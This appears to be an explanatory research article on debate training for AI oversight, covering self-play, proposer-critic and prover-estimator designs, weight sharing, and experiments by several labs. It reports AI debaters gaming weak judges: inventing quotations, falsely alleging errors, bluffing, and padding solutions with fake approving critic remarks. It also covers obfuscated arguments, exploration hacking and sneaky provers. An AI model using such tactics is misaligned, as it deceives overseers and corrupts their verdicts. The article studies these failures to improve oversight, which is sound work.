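# Separate models, leagues and asymmetric roles in debate training

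## How does one model come to argue both sides, and what can be changed?

Debate training trains AI models on questions whose answers human supervisors cannot easily check. Two debaters argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the debater who wins is rewarded. Usually both debaters are the same language model, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), under different prompts. The model therefore learns both to defend answers and to attack them, and some of the answers it attacks are true. To avoid this, researchers have tried or proposed giving the debaters different jobs or different weights, holding one debater fixed, drawing opponents from a varied pool, and training a new model only on what the honest side wrote.

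### The game and the hope behind it

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the original game in *AI safety via debate*. Both debaters see a question and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss. OpenAI, where the three worked, compared the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury that knows less than they do.

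"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports at the start, but each debater had a reason to bring up the fact that would undermine the other's case.

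All of this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, so training a model towards the best strategy also moves it towards honest answers. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question, to be tested in each setting. Their own evidence was limited. A judge program had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them. A search program played both sides, so the experiment tested the game rather than trained debaters.

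They also gave a theoretical reason for wanting an opponent at all. Write H for the judge and q for the question. A single model trying to persuade the judge succeeds if there is some statement x that makes H accept:

∃x H(q, x) = 1

With an opponent, x must also survive every possible reply y:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further round adds another layer. With perfect play and enough rounds, a judge that can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long they take. Real models do not play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy. Still, it shows why the attacker is needed, because without the "for every reply y" condition the judge would go back to believing whatever sounds best.

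The attacks in a debate are needed only during training. Afterward, the model can give its opening answer and stop.

### One self-play update, with numbers

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* includes pseudo-code that shows how a single training step works. The questions come from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and Anthropic cut the choices for each question down to one right and one wrong answer. Only the debater can read the passage, so the judge relies on the arguments and on quotations that an automatic text match has confirmed.

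A version of Claude 2 receives the question twice, once with instructions to argue for answer A and once with instructions to argue for answer B. It writes the two arguments separately, without seeing the opposing one. The judge reads both and gives each answer a logit, a raw score that converts into a probability. The rewards are then:

reward for the A argument = score(A) − score(B)

reward for the B argument = score(B) − score(A)

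The two sides' rewards always sum to zero. Anthropic at first added a bonus from a preference model, which scores how good a response looks in general, but later found that training gave similar results without it.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that A is the true answer and the judge scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, which corresponds to about 82% confidence in A. The argument for A gets a reward of +1.5 and the argument for B gets −1.5. The learning algorithm, PPO, uses both rewards to update the single set of weights. The update makes arguments like the winning one more likely when the model is prompted to defend A, and arguments like the losing one less likely when it is prompted to defend B.

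In another question, A is again true but the argument for B is more persuasive. The judge scores A at 0.3 and B at 1.1, which makes it 69% confident in the wrong answer. The false argument gets a reward of +0.8 and the true one gets −0.8. This time the weight update makes the model more likely to produce the deceptive argument and less likely to produce the honest one. The formula is the same in both cases because it doesn't include the correct answer.

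The trouble need not fade as the true side wins more often. The prompt decides which side the model argues, so the model cannot respond to defeat by abandoning the false answer; it can only argue for it better. PPO, as normally run, also compares each reward with the expected reward, so the false side can keep improving even if it loses every debate. For example, if false arguments have been losing by 1.5 on average and a new one loses by only 0.5, its reward is 1.0 higher than expected, and the update makes that argument more likely.

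Before starting reinforcement learning, Anthropic checked that the model would produce reasonable arguments for wrong answers. One failure it hoped to avoid was the model refusing to do so. The debater's Elo rating (a chess-style measure of who beats whom) rose during training. A rough reading of about 30 debates suggested that the model was getting better at finding the best evidence for whichever answer it had to defend.

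### Assigned answers and chosen answers

In Anthropic's procedure, the experimenters supply both answers and assign them to the debaters without asking the model what it thinks the answer is. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One copy defended the correct answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that human annotators had marked as the best distractor. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in its side at the end of the debate.

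The algorithm, a variant of direct preference optimization, takes two speeches for the same side of the same question and makes the higher-scoring one more likely. A speech for a false answer is therefore compared only with other speeches for that answer. Each of two training iterations added 7,512 such pairs, drawn from both sides of 1,252 questions. After training, the judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often than before. This result is encouraging for debate as an aid to judges, but it is little evidence of whether the debater would answer a question honestly, since the debater never had to answer one.

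In the game Irving and colleagues described, the debaters choose their own answers. Both may argue for the same answer, and neither is told to fool the judge. A model that finds true answers easier to defend can start giving them, which is the change in behaviour that debate training aims for. Some incentive to mislead remains, because a debater that has already committed to a wrong answer still does better if the judge believes it. But choosing lets the model avoid defending a wrong answer, which it can't do if one is assigned to it.

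Experimenters still assign sides, partly because debaters who choose their own may agree, which leaves the judge nothing to decide. Assignment also gives a clean test, because if an honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the better strategy. Irving and colleagues assigned sides in their digit experiment. NYU's Alignment Research Group, where Arnesen and colleagues did their work, argued that training to win should in theory carry over to truthfulness, since the judge should most reward speeches that defend the correct side. That may be right, but it is a prediction about which side the model will choose when the prompt leaves that open, and training on assigned answers never rewards or penalises that choice.

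Some designs fall in between. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's verdict supplies the reward. The proposer chooses its own answer to a maths problem, so it is free to be honest. The critic's reward rises as the judge turns against that answer, even when the answer is correct.

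### The worry, and why self-play is still the default

The model that people end up using has also been rewarded for arguing successfully against the truth, and only a prompt separates that behaviour from its ordinary answers. In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, roughly half of each training batch went to the critic. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff, routinely making up quotations and falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. The same weights were producing the answers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives one reason to expect the critic's habits to spread to those answers. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, rewarding the critic for fabricated quotations could change the character the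 model uses in every role, although this extends the paper's idea to a new case. There is little evidence so far either way. With the weakened judge, proposers trained against the bluffing critic were still more accurate than those trained with no critic, but accuracy at maths is a poor measure of honesty, and Kenton and colleagues left the link to deception for future work.

Irving and colleagues were uneasy about training a powerful system to be convincing, but argued that ordinary reinforcement learning can already produce agents that fool their reward functions, even without debate. A companion post, Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, goes further and presents debate as protection against emergent misalignment, where a narrow bad habit learned in training leads to bad behaviour generally. If habits spread this way, a critic's habits could spread too.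 The case for debate then depends on whether it prevents more cheating in the proposer than it teaches the critic.

Self-play remains the default mainly because it keeps the debaters evenly matched. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that Bob cannot refute, which would make the verdict unreliable. Sharing weights gives them the same underlying ability at every step, and as one side improves, the other faces a harder task. Kenton and colleagues note that separate weights would also double the memory footprint, though they suspect that the two roles interfere with each other's learning when they share weights. Self-play had already succeeded in Go, chess and Dota 2, which made it the natural first choice.

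### Four things a designer can change

Irving and colleagues considered and rejected the simplest remedy, which is to stop rewarding attacks, for instance by rewarding both debaters when both are honest. They thought this would make matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, so the two debaters could agree on lies that sound consistent and both collect the reward. Attacks therefore have to stay somewhere in training, but a designer can choose which debater attacks, which weights learn from it, which opponents each debater faces, and what to keep after training.

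Both debaters can propose answers, or one can propose while the other criticises. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a third arrangement, prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks its argument into smaller claims and an estimator assigns a probability to each. Players with different roles do not need different weights, and in that sketch the agent in training comprises both players.

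The two debaters can share one set of weights that learns from both sides, each can have its own, or one can learn while the other stays frozen. Results on freezing the critic disagree. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics did no better than having no critic, whereas Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), found a fixed critic about as useful as an optimised one. But they did no training; they sampled many outputs and favoured those that the judge scored best for each side. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the proposer instead and training the critic further, to check for exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. If the proposer's reward barely drops, that is some evidence it was already playing its best.

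The choice of opponents matters because a debater that trains only against its current self can lose skills. Irving and colleagues describe how this might happen. Both debaters become honest and, for lack of practice, lose the ability to expose lies. Then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Adding a pool of opponents saved from earlier in training sometimes prevents this. The first AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions did not. A league adds exploiters to the pool, which are trained only to find weaknesses in other members.

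Ending every deployed conversation at the opening answer doesn't remove the attacker's training from the weights. A developer can delete a critic that has its own weights, but with shared weights there is nothing separate to delete. Another option is distillation, which here means training a different model to imitate only what the honest side wrote.

| Design | Jobs | Weights that learn | Opponents | What is kept |
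|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | Same for both | One shared set | Current copy of itself | The whole model |
| Proposer and critic, shared weights | Different | One shared set | Current copy in the other role | The whole model |
| Separate weights | Usually different | Two sets | The other debater as it now stands | The proposer |
| Frozen adversary | Usually different | The proposer's only | One fixed critic | The proposer |
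| League | Same or different | The main debater's and the exploiters' | Current, past and specialised members | The main debater |
| Distilling the honest side | Any | Any during debate, then a fresh model's | Any | The fresh model |

The designs in the table can be combined. For example, a league can include a frozen critic, and distillation can follow any of the other designs because it requires only transcripts and a way to tell which side was honest.

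## What changes when one debater proposes and the other only criticises?

In the proposer-critic protocol, only one debater gives an answer, and the other argues that it is wrong without having to offer a better one. Most of the evidence on how this works in training comes from mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

1. The proposer reads a problem, reasons in a private section that nobody else sees, and writes a visible solution ending in a final answer.
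2. The critic reads the problem and the visible solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and names a winner. Its instructions tell it to choose the proposer if the final answer is correct and the critic if it isn't.

In a longer version, the proposer writes a rebuttal before the judge decides. The verdict still depends on the original answer, so the proposer cannot use the rebuttal to correct a mistake.

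Kenton and colleagues sampled eight votes from the judge for each debate. The proposer's reward was its share of the votes and the critic's was the remainder, so six votes out of eight gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The proposer's rebuttal earned the same reward as the solution it defended.

In each debate, the training program picks one turn at random to train. It plays the debate once up to that turn, samples several responses there, and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. It updates the weights using only those responses. After training, developers keep only the proposer's first turn.

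### What the design removes and what it leaves

The proposer chooses which answer to defend, so it is never assigned a false one. If it can solve the problem, the correct answer is usually the safest choice. The design also guarantees a disagreement, whereas two debaters who both choose their own answers may choose the same one.

The critic has no such choice. If the proposer's answer is correct and the critic admits it, all eight votes will probably go to the proposer and the critic will get nothing, which is about the worst it can do. If the critic instead quibbles about the wording of the problem and wins one vote, it gets 0.125.

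The critic also attacks correct answers more often as training succeeds. When experimenters assign the answers, half of all speeches defend a false one. If the proposer instead chooses its own answer and is right three times in four, three quarters of critiques attack a correct answer. Critic turns make up about half of each batch, so roughly three eighths of the training goes into arguing against the truth, and that share approaches one half as the proposer's accuracy approaches 100%. The design no longer assigns false answers to the proposer, but it reduces the total training against the truth by much less than one might expect.

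Adding a rebuttal brings back part of the incentive problem that the design removed. A proposer whose first answer was wrong now earns its reward by defending that answer, and its prompt instructs it to argue as hard as it can against the critique, with no exception for correct critiques.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The model played both roles, using the same weights for each. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with fixed weights. Alone, it solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The debater started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

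They compared debate with two other ways of training the same starting model. In the single-player baseline, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In the roofline, which approximates the best achievable result, an answer checker replaced the judge and rewarded the proposer for matching the reference answer. The debate runs used reference answers only to measure progress.

| Training | Where the reward comes from | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
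|---|---|---|
| Single-player baseline | The judge, reading the solution | 0.726 |
| Debate without a rebuttal | The judge, reading the solution and critique | 0.747 |
| Roofline | A match with the reference answer | 0.773 |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the roofline:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) ≈ 0.45

The gain is about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The figures pool four debate runs, which had different word limits and prompts, and three baseline runs. The roofline had only one run.

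The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, accuracy fell while reward kept rising, whereas under debate it levelled off and stayed there for many more steps. On tasks without reference answers, a developer cannot see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that holds its level is more useful than the two-point difference alone would make it.

The judge's verdicts followed a similar pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and around 0 when the verdicts bear no relation to the truth:

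MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)]

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepted, TN the number of wrong answers it rejected, FP the number of wrong answers it accepted, and FN the number of correct answers it rejected. The coefficient falls when either the proposer or the critic fools the judge, so it is a better measure here than the proposer's reward. It fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer under debate.

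Transcripts show that the baseline proposer was winning by filling its solutions with approving remarks in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500. One problem asks in how many orders a secretary might type the letters left in a pile after lunch. The proposer answered 128 because it overlooked that the last letter could arrive at different points in the afternoon. Its solution included lines in which "Bob" found no flaws, and the judge accepted it.

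Proposers trained with a critic did not pick up this trick, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Some critiques were also very good. In one debate, the proposer had found a minimum by assuming that a sum could reach its lower bound. The critic pointed out that at this value a cubic equation has only one real root, but the problem needs three positive ones. The judge checked the point and ruled against the proposer.

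### Reward against prompt

The critic's default prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth and who should confirm a correct solution. An alternative prompt asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and both prompts led to the same behaviour. The critic pointed to skipped steps, some of them real gaps, and objected to ambiguities such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

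Training also overrode bad instructions to the proposer, but not to the critic. Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. They started with very low accuracy, learned to ignore the instruction, and reached about the same peak as proposers with the ordinary prompt. A critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training. Prompts made little lasting difference in either role, because the reward pushed a single set of weights towards solving the problem as proposer and discrediting the solution as critic.

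An obvious alternative is to reward the critic for being right, which Kenton and colleagues tried using reference answers and a proposer with fixed weights. A critic that only had to label solutions correct or incorrect learned to do so reasonably well. A critic rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge seldom changed its verdict. In preliminary runs, debates that allowed draws did no better than the baseline. Rewarding a critic for being right also requires reference answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

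### Word limits and the last word

The stable results depended on keeping critiques short. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques and rebuttals, but not solutions or private reasoning, to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit. Without limits, critiques became much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. With the 150-word limit, accuracy held up, but the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated.

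They conclude that judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless designers restrict the players. A word limit is a blunt restriction that may suppress some of the critiques most needed in debate, since explaining a subtle error to a weak judge can take more than 150 words.

The critic's advantage comes partly from moving second. It reads the solution before deciding what to attack, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any criticism. Kenton and colleagues see some merit in this, because it forces the proposer to be very convincing from the start. But the same advantage also helps a critic that is bluffing.

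If the proposer gets a rebuttal, the critic no longer speaks last. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, this made no difference. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The weakened judge did best when it saw a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. Proposer accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, accuracy came close to what the standard judge had achieved without one. The debates themselves were poor, though, with the proposer answering the critic's bluffs with capital letters and accusations of its own.

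Debate probably doesn't help if the judge is too weak. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal ran debates on code and logic without training the debaters, and debate improved on their baselines only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

### More accurate answers from a judge that was getting worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a smaller experiment by another group at about the same time. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and its main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a dataset of competition questions. In one version of the debate, the critic spoke again after the rebuttal and so had the last word. The experiment used a single random seed, so small differences between runs are hard to interpret.

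Proposer accuracy rose throughout, and with the Llama judge, debate's final accuracy was between the single-player baseline and the ground-truth roofline. But the judge also got worse. When the critic spoke last, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after about fifty training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms. Sometimes it first agreed that the solution looked right, then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with Qwen3-30B as the judge, and the different methods' accuracies were hard to tell apart with that judge.

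Proposers improved even though the judge rejected so many correct answers, probably because the training algorithm compared each proposal with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge accepts 15% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones. It rejects most answers, but correct ones still do better than average, so the update makes them more likely. Learning stops only when the critic's attacks work equally well on correct and incorrect answers.

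Kenton and colleagues suspect that the setup explains much of the difference from their own results. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this led the researchers to weaken it by capping its responses at 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). The experiments also differed in the judge, the length of critiques and who spoke last, so it's unclear which of these kept the Gemini judge stable. Both experiments produced critics that attacked correct answers using whatever tactics worked.

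### Does the critic's honesty matter if nobody keeps its turns?

In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues argue that it mostly does not matter whether the critic is honest. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the best available case whether or not the client is guilty. The critic's purpose is to put the proposer's solution under as much pressure as possible. Developers throw the critique away afterwards, so only the proposer's first turn needs to be correct and aligned. On this view, a critic that lies is part of debate working as intended, although they admit that the critic's demands in capital letters fell short of the attorney they had in mind.

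The argument is sound for the text of the critique, but if the proposer and critic share weights, deleting that text does not undo the training. Whether that training affects the proposer's first turn has to be tested.

In the transcripts, Kenton and colleagues found that the proposer's solutions looked much the same with the weakened judge, when the critic was fabricating quotations, as with the standard judge. This is mildly reassuring, but a solution to an algebra problem gives a model little opportunity to misquote anyone, so the proposer could have a habit of misquoting that didn't show.

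People also ask deployed models to review code, mark essays and check other models' work, and these requests look much more like the critic's prompt than the proposer's. A model that has learned over many debates that confirming good work earns no reward might find faults that aren't there. Kenton and colleagues report no test of this, and discarding the critic's turns would not prevent the problem.

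Dishonest critiques can also harm the proposer by making the judge's verdicts less reliable. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that learning through debate can be very sensitive to noise in the verifier's feedback. But noise doesn't always stop a proposer from learning, since the Qwen proposers kept improving under a very unreliable judge. The paper also proves that opposing debaters can work less well than cooperating ones, though Irving and colleagues objected to cooperation in 2018 because two debaters who gain by agreeing can agree on a lie.

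### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a different asymmetry, changing what the second player is rewarded for, to deal with obfuscated arguments. In many debate protocols, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the opponent picks one to challenge. A dishonest debater can obfuscate by splitting the claim so that a flaw certainly exists but nobody can find it.

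Suppose a debater says that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number has factors. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts that no range contains a factor. One of those assertions is false, but the opponent can't identify it without factoring the number, which may be infeasible. A critic that must point to the error loses, even though it knows there is one.

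In prover-estimator debate, the second player only has to say how likely each claim is.

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The protocol checks whether these fit the estimator's earlier figure. If they disagree with it in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains and the estimator loses by the same amount.
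5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats until it reaches something a human can judge directly.

The estimator can handle the prime-number trick by reporting its uncertainty. If there are ten ranges and it can't tell which contains a factor, it gives each assertion a 90% chance of being true while also reporting that one of them must be false. The prover can't tell which range it is either, so it will most likely pick a true assertion, where the estimate is off by only 0.1, and will gain little on average.

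Honest arguments must be stable to succeed. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A sixth of all studies would have to be overturned to erase the majority, and this argument has ρ = 4. A proof that needs all q of its steps has ρ = q, because an error in any step breaks it.

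The rewards grow by a factor of ρ with each round, so the estimator loses more by lying about a true claim than by being honest. Suppose ρ = 2, there is one round of splitting before the human check, and the prover correctly says that a claim is true. If the estimator agrees with certainty, the prover receives only a starting reward of 1/4. If the estimator instead gives the claim a probability of zero, the prover gets no starting reward and says that the estimate is too low. Honest probabilities for the subclaims would then contradict the zero, and the estimator would lose 1/2. To avoid the contradiction, it has to be wrong by at least 1/2 about some subclaim, but then it loses 1/2 at the human check. Either way, lying doubles its loss from 1/4 to 1/2. A critic facing a correct answer has no comparable reason to be honest.

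The main theorem extends this to any number of rounds. With d rounds of splitting, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is also an estimator that holds the prover's expected reward to

P(the prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error term that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. The prover therefore does best by being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in an earlier version of the theorem, which came from the definition of stability; the result here is the corrected one.

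The guarantee has two limitations. The estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, and the protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument. Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscation problem in 2020, raised the second in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should much change people's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. In Barnes's view, one could always stay safe by ignoring arguments that might be obfuscated, and the hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look similar. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the original examples. Irving agreed that the paper did not settle how often the problem arises in practice.

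Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the second debater, the estimator, several times for each update to the first, the prover. The theory assumes that the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds a good response to it, so the prover should learn from debates against an opponent that has had time to adapt.

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried this with small models. The prover and estimator began as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B and debated QuALITY questions, with stronger language models replacing the human at the end. Guan and Hou updated the estimator at every iteration and the prover at every fifth. They trained the estimator directly to match the stronger models' labels for the subclaims, which gave it more help than the protocol's own payoffs would.

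Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's outputs barely differed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept giving answers close to 50%.

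Guan and Hou see a structural mismatch between what the protocol rewards and what gradient-based training can learn. They say the results do not refute the protocol, and they list the small models and shallow debates among their limitations. The small models seem the more likely explanation, because a prover that hardly changes has not found a way to exploit the estimator, and one that can't break a claim into relevant parts can't supply the stable arguments the theorem assumes.

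## What do separate weights for the two debaters change?

The main argument for separate weights is that the critic's reward never directly updates the proposer. But the proposer still learns from verdicts that the critic has influenced, and it may have known how to argue for false answers before debate training. Separate weights can slow learning, because training one role can improve the other when they share weights.

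### From two prompts to two unrelated models

The least separate arrangement is one model with two prompts, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

Another option is to freeze the base model and train a separate adapter for each debater. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), learns two matrices, B and A, that are much thinner than the model's large weight matrix W, and adds their product to W. The proposer runs on W + B₁A₁ and the critic on W + B₂A₂. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest adapter had about 250 million parameters, or 2% of the model. Deleting the critic's adapter removes everything the critic learned in training and leaves the base model unchanged.

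Two full copies of one model begin with the same knowledge and habits, then drift apart as each learns its role. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, did this with Qwen models in red-teaming, where an attacker writes prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a defender. They couldn't do the same with Llama because the safety-trained model refused to write attacks, so they used a version without the refusals as the attacker. The debaters can also come from different model families, though one may then be much stronger than the other.

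| Arrangement | What the debaters still share | What developers can delete |
|---|---|---|
| One model, two prompts | All the weights | The critic's prompt |
| One base, two adapters | The frozen base | The critic's adapter |
| Two full copies | Their starting weights | The critic's whole model |
| Two unrelated models | Perhaps some training text | The critic's whole model |

None of these deletions removes abilities the proposer already had. Anthropic's debater, for example, could write reasonable arguments for wrong answers before reinforcement learning. Paulus and colleagues oppose shared weights, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted will "necessarily be unsafe" as a defender. That seems too strong, since a model can be capable of something under one prompt and reliably avoid it under another. If it were true, separate weights wouldn't help much either, because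 almost any capable model can write a misleading argument on request. It matters more whether training as a critic makes misleading arguments more likely under ordinary prompts.

### How one role's update affects the other

Sharing weights can help or hurt the proposer, depending on how similar the changes are that the two roles call for. Let gA be the proposer's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises its reward fastest, and gB the critic's. If each role fills half the batch and the learning rate is η, one update changes the shared weights by

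Δθ = η(½gA + ½gB)

Against the critic as it was before the update, the proposer's expected reward changes by about gA·Δθ, which gives

gain ≈ (η/2)(|gA|² + gA·gB)

The first term comes from the proposer's own half of the batch and the second from the critic's half. If both gradients have length 1, the second term is the cosine of the angle between them. Leaving out η, the gain is:

| Cosine | Calculation | Proposer's gain |
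|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | ½(1 − 0.6) | 0.2 |
| 0 | ½(1 + 0) | 0.5 |
| +0.6 | ½(1 + 0.6) | 0.8 |

With separate weights and the same step size, the gain is always 0.5, so separation helps in the top row and hurts in the bottom one. A positive cosine is quite possible, because finding mistakes in someone else's algebra takes much the same knowledge as avoiding them in one's own. With shared weights, the gain also depends on the relative size of the gradients. If the critic's gradient is twice as long as the proposer's and the cosine is −0.6, the gain is ½(1 − 1.2) = −0.1, and the update makes the proposer worse.

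One might expect gB to be exactly −gA, since one debater's gain is the other's loss. That would be true if both gradients measured how the weights affect the entire debate. In practice, the training program calculates each role's gradient only from the text that role wrote. If R is the proposer's share of the judge's votes, then

gA = E[R ∇log π(solution | problem)]

gB = −E[R ∇log π(critique | problem, solution)]

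The critic's reward is 1 − R, but the constant 1 doesn't change the expected gradient, so the reward can be treated as −R. The two rewards then have opposite signs, but they multiply gradients for different text. Making a solution more likely and making a critique less likely require different changes to the weights, and those changes can reinforce each other, conflict or be unrelated.

La Malfa and colleagues derive a similar expression for an attacker and a defender. They conclude that the two gradients conflict and leave the model at a compromise where it does neither job well. The expression alone doesn't establish this, because the outcome depends on the cosine between the two gradients, which has to be measured.

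### How large is the interference?

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured this conflict in red-teaming with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the model played both roles on 250 harmful requests, the average cosine between the two gradients from the same conversation was −0.010. Chance alone would typically produce about ±0.003, and 66% of the conversations had a negative cosine, so the conflict is real. But in the formula above, it lowers the proposer's gain only from 0.5 to 0.495.

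The result also depends on the reward. When the reward was only the judge's final verdict, instead of scores for each turn, the cosine was −0.057, which would lower the gain to about 0.47. When the rewards were removed and each role was trained to make its own text more likely, the cosine was +0.059. The two roles' texts therefore have something in common, and the opposing rewards put the roles in conflict.

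Even these figures may overstate the problem, since each training update averages over many conversations. The attacker's gradient from one conversation and the defender's from another had an average cosine of +0.001. A batch of N conversations has N attacker-defender pairs of gradients from the same conversation and N(N − 1) pairs from different conversations. If the gradients are of similar length, the pairs from different conversations would outweigh the conflict within conversations in batches of more than about a dozen. However, +0.001 is so close to zero that it may be noise.

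However, the conflict was stronger in some parts of the network, reaching −0.034 in one type of layer, and small effects can add up over thousands of updates. Attacking and defending may also overlap less than arguing for and against a solution.

A more basic limitation is that the formula measures reward, not honesty. Suppose one change to the shared weights teaches the critic to invent quotations and also makes the proposer's solutions more persuasive. The cosine would be positive, so the formula would count the change as help, even though this is exactly what people worry about. A small or positive cosine is therefore weak evidence that sharing weights is safe.

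With separate adapters, the direct interference is exactly zero because the two updates change different parameters. *Reflections and Fragments* proves this and warns that the attacker still influences the defender through the conversations it creates. In a debate without a rebuttal, the proposer never reads the critique, so the critic can influence the proposer only through the judge's verdict. With a rebuttal, the proposer also learns to respond to what the critic writes.

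### OpenAI's helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) gave opposing roles to one model, then trained one of those roles separately as a check. They wanted a model's solutions to grade-school maths problems to be easy to verify. They used a large GPT-4-family model as the prover and a smaller one as the verifier, which scored how convincing each solution was. The verifier judged one solution at a time, with no reply from another model, so this wasn't a debate.

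In each round, they first trained a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained the prover, randomly prompting it to be either "helpful" and write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, or "sneaky" and write incorrect solutions that convinced it. Both models restarted from their original weights every round, and only the verifier's mix of training examples changed.

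For each problem and role, let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of the attempts. The reward was:

- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution's correctness matches the role
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the correctness doesn't match
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative

A wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average earns +0.8 in the sneaky role and −0.8 in the helpful one, and both values update the same weights.

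Over successive rounds, the helpful role became more accurate, and people with 45 seconds per solution got better at judging its work. But within each round, the helpful role's accuracy rose and then fell towards the end. Kirchner and colleagues say this is "potentially" because the helpful role shared weights with the sneaky one.

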